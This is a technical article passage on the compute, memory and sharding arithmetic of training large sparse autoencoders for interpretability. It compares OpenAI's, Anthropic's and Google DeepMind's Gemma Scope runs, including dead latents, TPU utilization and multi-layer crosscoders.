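| 512 | 2 | 10% | 8 | 0.8% |

The loss could be anywhere from under 1% to 21%. A larger k might or might not reduce it, because on 512 shards the loss rises up to k = 256 before it falls. Anyone trying to reproduce the run would need to know k, the number of latent shards and the rounding rule. The paper's error figures already include whatever harm the limit did during training, so the uncertainty matters more for reproducing the run than for judging the quality of OpenAI's result.

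### Anthropic's three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly to save computation, since it is narrower than the hidden layer of the model's feed-forward blocks. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

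The activation rule was ReLU, with a penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder column:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert W^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2$$

Here f_i(x) is the activation of latent i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the column length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns to match. This objective works well when latents are split across accelerators, because neither the activation rule nor the penalty requires the accelerators to exchange data.

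The paper doesn't disclose Sonnet's size, which Anthropic withheld for safety and competitive reasons. Its description of the SAE training also omits the accelerator type, number of accelerators, sharding method and token count. The version Anthropic posted to arXiv in May 2026, two years after the original, leaves that description unchanged.

Some memory requirements can be estimated without those details. Training with Adam in 32-bit precision takes 32d bytes per latent. The smallest dictionary would fit on one 80 GB accelerator only if Sonnet's activations had fewer than about 2,400 numbers, barely more than those of Gemma 2 2B. The largest would need 825 GB even if Sonnet's activations had only 768 numbers, like those of GPT-2 small. Anthropic therefore must have divided the 34-million-latent dictionary among accelerators or kept much of its training state in other memory.

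The largest run may have used batches of around 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. For details of its method, the paper refers to an update that Anthropic published in April 2024, which Gao and colleagues cite as an example of work with batches of that size. If the run used 4,096 tokens per batch, full copies of the dictionary would have exchanged 16,384 times as much data per step as latent shards (2n/B). Anthropic therefore more likely split the latents, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

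Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to choose the length of their largest run. They fitted these laws to find the best way to divide a compute budget between latents and training steps, given that computation is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, so with four times the compute, the best dictionary had more than twice as many latents and needed more than twice as much memory. At least over the range they tested, a lab that follows this rule can't use a larger compute budget just by training the same dictionary for longer on the same accelerators.

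### Memory spent on dead latents

The share of dead latents rose with width in Anthropic's runs, from 2% to 35% to 65%. To compare memory across the two companies, the table below assumes 0.49 MB per latent, the figure estimated for OpenAI. That figure may be wrong for Sonnet, but the shares and the last column don't depend on it.

| SAE | Live latents | Dead latents | Memory for dead latents | Latents stored per live one |
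|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1 million | 1.03 million | 0.02 million | 0.01 TB | 1.02 |
| Anthropic, 4 million | 2.7 million | 1.5 million | 0.7 TB | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 34 million | 11.7 million | 21.8 million | 10.7 TB | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, 16 million | 15.6 million | 1.2 million | 0.6 TB | 1.08 |

Increasing the dictionary from 4 million to 34 million latents added 29.4 million, but only about 9 million more were live at the end of training. More than two-thirds of the added memory was therefore used for dead latents, which also waste computation in the encoder.

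The two companies used different language models, activation rules and training lengths, so comparing their runs doesn't isolate the cause of dead latents. OpenAI's tests give better evidence. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in Gao and colleagues' two-million-latent SAEs on GPT-2 small. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from initializing the encoder and decoder to match and from giving dead latents extra training. ReLU doesn't seem to be the cause, since OpenAI's ReLU baselines had about as few dead latents as its TopK models, or fewer. But those baselines had their own countermeasures and were much narrower than Anthropic's largest dictionary. Anthropic's researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

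Reviving latents also takes memory. With 512 shards and one copy, the second reconstruction's 3 GiB per GPU adds up to 1.6 TB, almost three times what OpenAI's remaining dead latents occupy. Reviving them is still worthwhile if the alternative is a dictionary like Anthropic's, because if 65% of OpenAI's latents were dead, they would waste 5.4 TB of its 8.2 TB. Microbatches could also shrink the second reconstruction, but a dead latent occupies its memory throughout the run.

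Some latents counted as dead may just activate rarely. A latent that activates on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of staying inactive over a sample of that size. The dead share could therefore overstate how many latents are wasted, though nothing in either paper suggests that rare latents make up much of Anthropic's 65%.

Training code could instead delete dead latents and free their memory, but this would leave the shards uneven unless the code also moved latents between accelerators. In OpenAI's tests with either countermeasure, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell, so deleting them at the peak would have removed many that later became active.

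## Gemma Scope on TPUs

Google DeepMind has published more about its hardware than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Lieberum and colleagues report the chips, their layout, the number format and the time per training step. The widths of Gemma's activations are also public, so most of the arithmetic for these runs can use reported values.

### Chips and shards in 2024

The group trained most of Gemma Scope's SAEs on 4x2 grids of eight TPU v3 chips. Some SAEs, especially the widest, ran on four or sixteen of the newer TPU v5p chips, in a 2x2x1 or 2x2x4 layout. All experiments used 32-bit precision and batches of 4,096 tokens. The SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion.

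The SAEs with 16,384 latents used as much data parallelism as possible. All wider SAEs used as much tensor parallelism as possible, which spread their latents over all the chips.

Google trained the Gemma language models in nearly the opposite way. According to *Gemma 2*, the 9B model trained on 4,096 chips as 1,024 copies, each split across only four chips. The 27B model had 768 copies, each split across eight. Language models train on much larger batches than SAEs, so exchanging gradients requires less communication per token.

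### The 45-millisecond step

In one example from Lieberum et al., eight TPU v3 chips processed a batch in 45 milliseconds for a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 latents. They estimate that this is about 50.8% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed.

For Gemma 2 9B's residual stream, with d = 3,584, this SAE has 0.94 billion parameters. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 23.1 trillion operations. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists a peak of 123 trillion operations per second per chip, which gives

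$$\frac{23.1 \times 10^{12}}{0.045 \times 8 \times 123 \times 10^{12}} = 52\%$$

A step of 46.2 milliseconds would give exactly 50.8%, so the reported figures agree to within about 3%.

The count of six includes the gradient with respect to the input, which training an SAE doesn't require. With only the five necessary multiplications, utilization would be 43%. But the example doesn't specify where in the model the activations came from. Gemma Scope also has SAEs on the attention heads' outputs, which in Gemma 2 9B are 4,096 numbers wide. At that width, five multiplications in 45 milliseconds would give 49.7%, so the reported figure could come from counting either five or six multiplications.

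The "32-bit precision" in Gemma Scope almost certainly refers to how the chips stored numbers and updated weights, not how they multiplied. The utilization above 40% is relative to the official peak for 16-bit multiplication, which would be high for training that multiplied in full 32-bit precision. According to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*, TPUs by default convert 32-bit inputs to bf16 for matrix multiplication and add up the products in 32 bits. More exact modes split each number into several bf16 pieces and need at least three passes. With three passes, five multiplications at d = 3,584 would take at least 59 milliseconds on these chips, longer than the whole reported step.

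The same example shows why the group split this SAE by latent. With eight full copies, each chip would send 6.6 GB to exchange gradients. That would take 66 milliseconds at 100 GB per second, the one-way speed that How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* gives for one TPU v3 link. With the latents split across chips, summing the reconstructions takes about 1 millisecond. Small layouts also lack the wraparound links that close a ring of chips, which typically doubles communication time. Doubling would add only about 1 millisecond to a 45-millisecond step when the SAE is split by latent, compared with 66 milliseconds when each chip holds a full copy.

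If each chip held a full copy of the autoencoder, each would also repeat the full Adam update. This would move 26 GB through each chip's memory, which takes 29 milliseconds at TPU v3's 900 GB per second. Splitting the latents across chips cuts this to about 4 milliseconds.

Lieberum and colleagues also mention that each chip reuses its weights more when it gets the whole batch. A TPU v3 can perform 137 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs about 270 tokens to stay busy when reading 32-bit weights. If the batch were instead split among eight copies of the autoencoder, each would get 512 tokens, less than twice that number.

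### From disk to the host

Before training the SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on sequences of 1,024 tokens and saved the activations to disk, so the language model did not share memory with the SAEs during training. Storing 8 billion activations from one position in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 TiB. The whole project saved about 20 PiB, or roughly 20,000 TiB.

Gemma Scope reports that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Saved activations also let researchers retrain an SAE with a different sparsity penalty without running the language model again. Generating activations during training would be more attractive if all the settings were known in advance.

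Storage has to supply activations as fast as training uses them, though. A batch from Gemma 2 9B is 59 MB, so a run that uses one every 45 milliseconds reads 1.3 GB per second. This matches the group's statement that a single SAE on this model needs more than 1 GiB per second. An SAE with 16,384 latents does an eighth as much arithmetic per token, so if its steps were eight times as fast, it would need about 10 GB per second.

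DeepMind reduced this load by letting several training jobs share servers. Each server read one slice of the data and kept a buffer of batches, so jobs with different sparsity settings could use the same disk reads. If a slow job missed some batches, the server could loop through the data again. The jobs therefore didn't all receive the same activations in the same order, which the group considered acceptable given the gain in speed.

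### When sending a batch takes longer than using it

Each batch still has to travel from the host computer's memory to the chips over PCIe, a slower connection. How To Scale Your Model gives a typical speed of 15 GB per second per chip. The host can send the next batch while the chips work on the current one, so the transfer slows training only if it takes longer than the update.

Splitting the latents across devices makes this transfer larger because every device needs the whole batch. For wide SAEs, the update takes long enough that the extra transfer finishes while it runs. For narrow ones, the update finishes first and the chips sit idle until the data arrives.

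Gemma Scope therefore recommends the smallest degree of data sharding for which the data transfer takes slightly less time than the update. More sharding would add gradient traffic without reducing the time the chips wait for data.

The rule can be written as a formula. Let s be the number of parts into which the batch is divided, β the speed of the host connection per device, and F the total arithmetic speed that the devices achieve together. With 32-bit activations and six operations per parameter per token, the rule requires

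$$\frac{4Bd}{s\,\beta} < \frac{12\,nBd}{F} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{F}{3n\beta}$$

The batch size and the activation width cancel out, so the number of copies depends only on the number of latents and the hardware.

Each TPU v3 chip has two cores with separate memory, and How To Scale Your Model treats the cores as two accelerators. If the host sends every core its own copy of the batch, each core gets half the bandwidth of the chip's connection, or 7.5 GB per second. The 45-millisecond example implies a total speed of 513 trillion operations per second. With these values, one copy of the dictionary is enough above about 22,800 latents.

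The table assumes that the update time is proportional to the number of latents.

| Latents on eight TPU v3 chips | Update | Transfer with one copy | Copies by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5.6 ms | 7.8 ms | 2 |
| 32,768 | 11 ms | 7.8 ms | 1 |
| 131,072 | 45 ms | 7.8 ms | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 360 ms | 7.8 ms | 1 |

The estimated cutoff falls between 16,384 and 32,768 latents, where DeepMind also switched methods, but this agreement is partly luck. If the host sent each batch only once per chip and the cores passed it between them, the cutoff would be about 11,400 latents, and even the narrowest SAEs would need only one copy.

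The estimate also doesn't explain why the group used as many copies as possible for those SAEs instead of two. Eight copies would spend about 8 milliseconds exchanging gradients, which is longer than the update takes. The actual connection may have been slower than 15 GB per second, or fixed delays may have mattered more in such short steps. Lieberum and colleagues don't give timings for these runs.

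Faster chips raise the cutoff because they shorten the update without speeding up the host connection. On sixteen TPU v5p chips with the same utilization and 15 GB per second each, the cutoff would be about 85,000 latents.

Another solution is to send each token from the host to only one device, then share the tokens between devices over the faster links between chips. Llama Scope uses an all-gather to share activations that are already on the GPUs, and How To Scale Your Model loads a large matrix in these two steps in a worked problem. For a Gemma 2 9B batch, the host transfer would take about 0.5 milliseconds and the all-gather about 1 more. Together they would fit well within the 5.6-millisecond update, so even the SAEs with 16,384 latents could be split without any copies. Lieberum and colleagues don't mention trying this.

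### Room for a million latents

The million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B needs 120 GB, or 112 GiB, for weights, gradients and Adam's two moments. No single chip in the three layouts has that much memory. A TPU v3 chip has 32 GiB, and a TPU v5p chip has 95 GiB (Google Cloud, *TPU v5p*).

The table shows the SAE divided among the chips of each layout. It also includes the eight 32-bit arrays of pre-activations estimated from Goodfire's measurements, which total 128 GiB for a batch of 4,096. The last column gives the estimated time to train on 16 billion tokens, assuming every layout reaches the same utilization as the 45-millisecond example.

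| Layout | Memory per chip | Weights, gradients and moments | With eight tables | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 TPU v3 (4x2) | 32 GiB | 14 GiB | 30 GiB | 16 days |
| 4 TPU v5p (2x2x1) | 95 GiB | 28 GiB | 60 GiB | 9 days |
| 16 TPU v5p (2x2x4) | 95 GiB | 7 GiB | 15 GiB | 2 days |

The SAE's state fits in all three layouts. On TPU v3, eight tables would leave only 2 GiB per chip for everything else, so the program could easily run out of memory. But Goodfire's measurements come from PyTorch on a GPU, and DeepMind's code may have kept fewer tables. Leaving out the first moment, which Adam doesn't need when β₁ = 0, would free another 3.5 GiB per chip.

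So memory alone doesn't explain the use of TPU v5p for the widest SAEs. Training time is at least as good an explanation, since a million-latent run would take more than two weeks on eight TPU v3 chips. By the same estimate, an SAE with 131,072 latents would take one day.

DeepMind also had to train more than 400 SAEs for the release, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Only six layers across the two smaller Gemma 2 models have a million-latent SAE.

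### The same layout for Gemma 3

Google released a second collection in December 2025, for the Gemma 3 language models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that its single-layer SAEs used the same layout and sharding as the original. The batch size is still 4,096. The collection covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes million-latent SAEs on the residual stream at four layers of each model.

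The largest of these need more memory than any SAE in the first collection. Gemma 3 27B has activations 5,376 numbers wide (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*), so an SAE with a million latents has 11.3 billion parameters and needs 168 GiB for weights, gradients and moments. Split across eight TPU v3 chips, that is 21 GiB per chip, but eight tables would raise it to 37 GiB, which is too much. The same eight tables would take 74 GiB per chip on four TPU v5p chips, or 18.5 GiB on sixteen. If DeepMind's code used memory as heavily as Goodfire's, DeepMind must have trained these SAEs on the newer chips.

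Although the sharding stayed the same, the training objective changed in ways that affect what the shards exchange. The sparsity penalty now depends on how far the number of active latents, ‖f‖₀, is from a target L*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^{*}}\,\big(\lVert f \rVert_0 - L^{*}\big)^2$$

As with ByteDance's penalty, the chips have to add up each token's count of active latents. That is 4,096 numbers per step, compared with 22 million in the reconstructions for Gemma 3 27B.

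Another new penalty targets latents that are active too often, based on each latent's average activity over the batch. A chip that receives every token can calculate this average for its own latents, whereas copies of the autoencoder that process different tokens would have to combine their averages.

The group also used Matryoshka training. When the latents are split across chips, the chips have to sum a separate reconstruction for each nested dictionary, which increases the data sent in the main exchange. For a wide SAE, even with ten nested dictionaries, the chips would still send far less data than if each held a full copy of the SAE.

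Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, generally recommends using SAEs with 64 or 256 thousand latents rather than the widest in the collection.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

The second collection also includes cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, two kinds of dictionary that cover several layers at once. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents. In DeepMind's crosscoders, each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and any later one.

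Suppose there are L layers with m latents each. Every latent has one encoder row, but it has a separate decoder column for each layer it writes to. This gives

$$md\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right)$$

parameters, which grow roughly with the square of the number of layers. The reconstructions contain LBd numbers and grow only in proportion to L. Because copies exchange gradients and shards exchange reconstructions, adding layers strengthens the case for splitting. The table shows how each exchange compares with that of a single-layer SAE with the same number of latents per layer.

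| Layers | Gradients exchanged by copies | Reconstructions exchanged by shards | Increase in the ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (DeepMind's crosscoders) | 7× | 4× | 1.75× |
| 26 (Gemma 3 1B) | 189× | 26× | 7× |
| 62 (Gemma 3 27B) | 1,008× | 62× | 16× |

The last row is hypothetical, because Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

McDougall and colleagues handled this growth with "extreme model sharding", which spreads the decoder weights over many devices. They kept data sharding to a minimum to avoid slow all-reduces. They also used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels, so computation grew roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights that must be stored, so the sharding was still necessary.

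If the million latents in the widest crosscoder on Gemma 3 27B are the total for all four layers, spread evenly among them, the crosscoder has about 20 billion parameters and needs 294 GiB for weights, gradients and moments. Four TPU v5p chips could hold that, but not eight tables of pre-activations as well. Sixteen chips could hold both, at about 26 GiB per chip.

Sending data from the host could become the bottleneck again, which may be why the group used a little data sharding. A batch for this crosscoder contains activations from four layers and takes up 352 MB. Sending all of it to every chip would take 23 milliseconds at 15 GB per second. Sixteen TPU v5p chips working at half their peak speed could compute the pre-activations in about 13 milliseconds, and sparse kernels shorten the rest of the step. Splitting the batch between two copies of the model would halve the transfer time.

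The group also shortened the compute-intensive runs by starting them from finished single-layer SAEs, which are more efficient to train and parallelize. It took latents from each layer's SAE in turn and skipped any that resembled latents already taken from earlier layers. At first this left too many latents active per token, so the group gradually lowered the target number over 50,000 steps. The sparse kernels probably saved less time during those steps.

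McDougall and colleagues don't report the number or type of chips used in the multi-layer runs, the number of shards and copies, or the time per step. "Extreme" could mean sixteen chips or several hundred. They also don't say whether they divided the decoder across devices by latent, by output coordinate or by layer. A team planning a similar run would need to know this, because in the ByteDance study of cross-layer transcoders, dividing the decoder by coordinate instead of by latent nearly halved the time per step.
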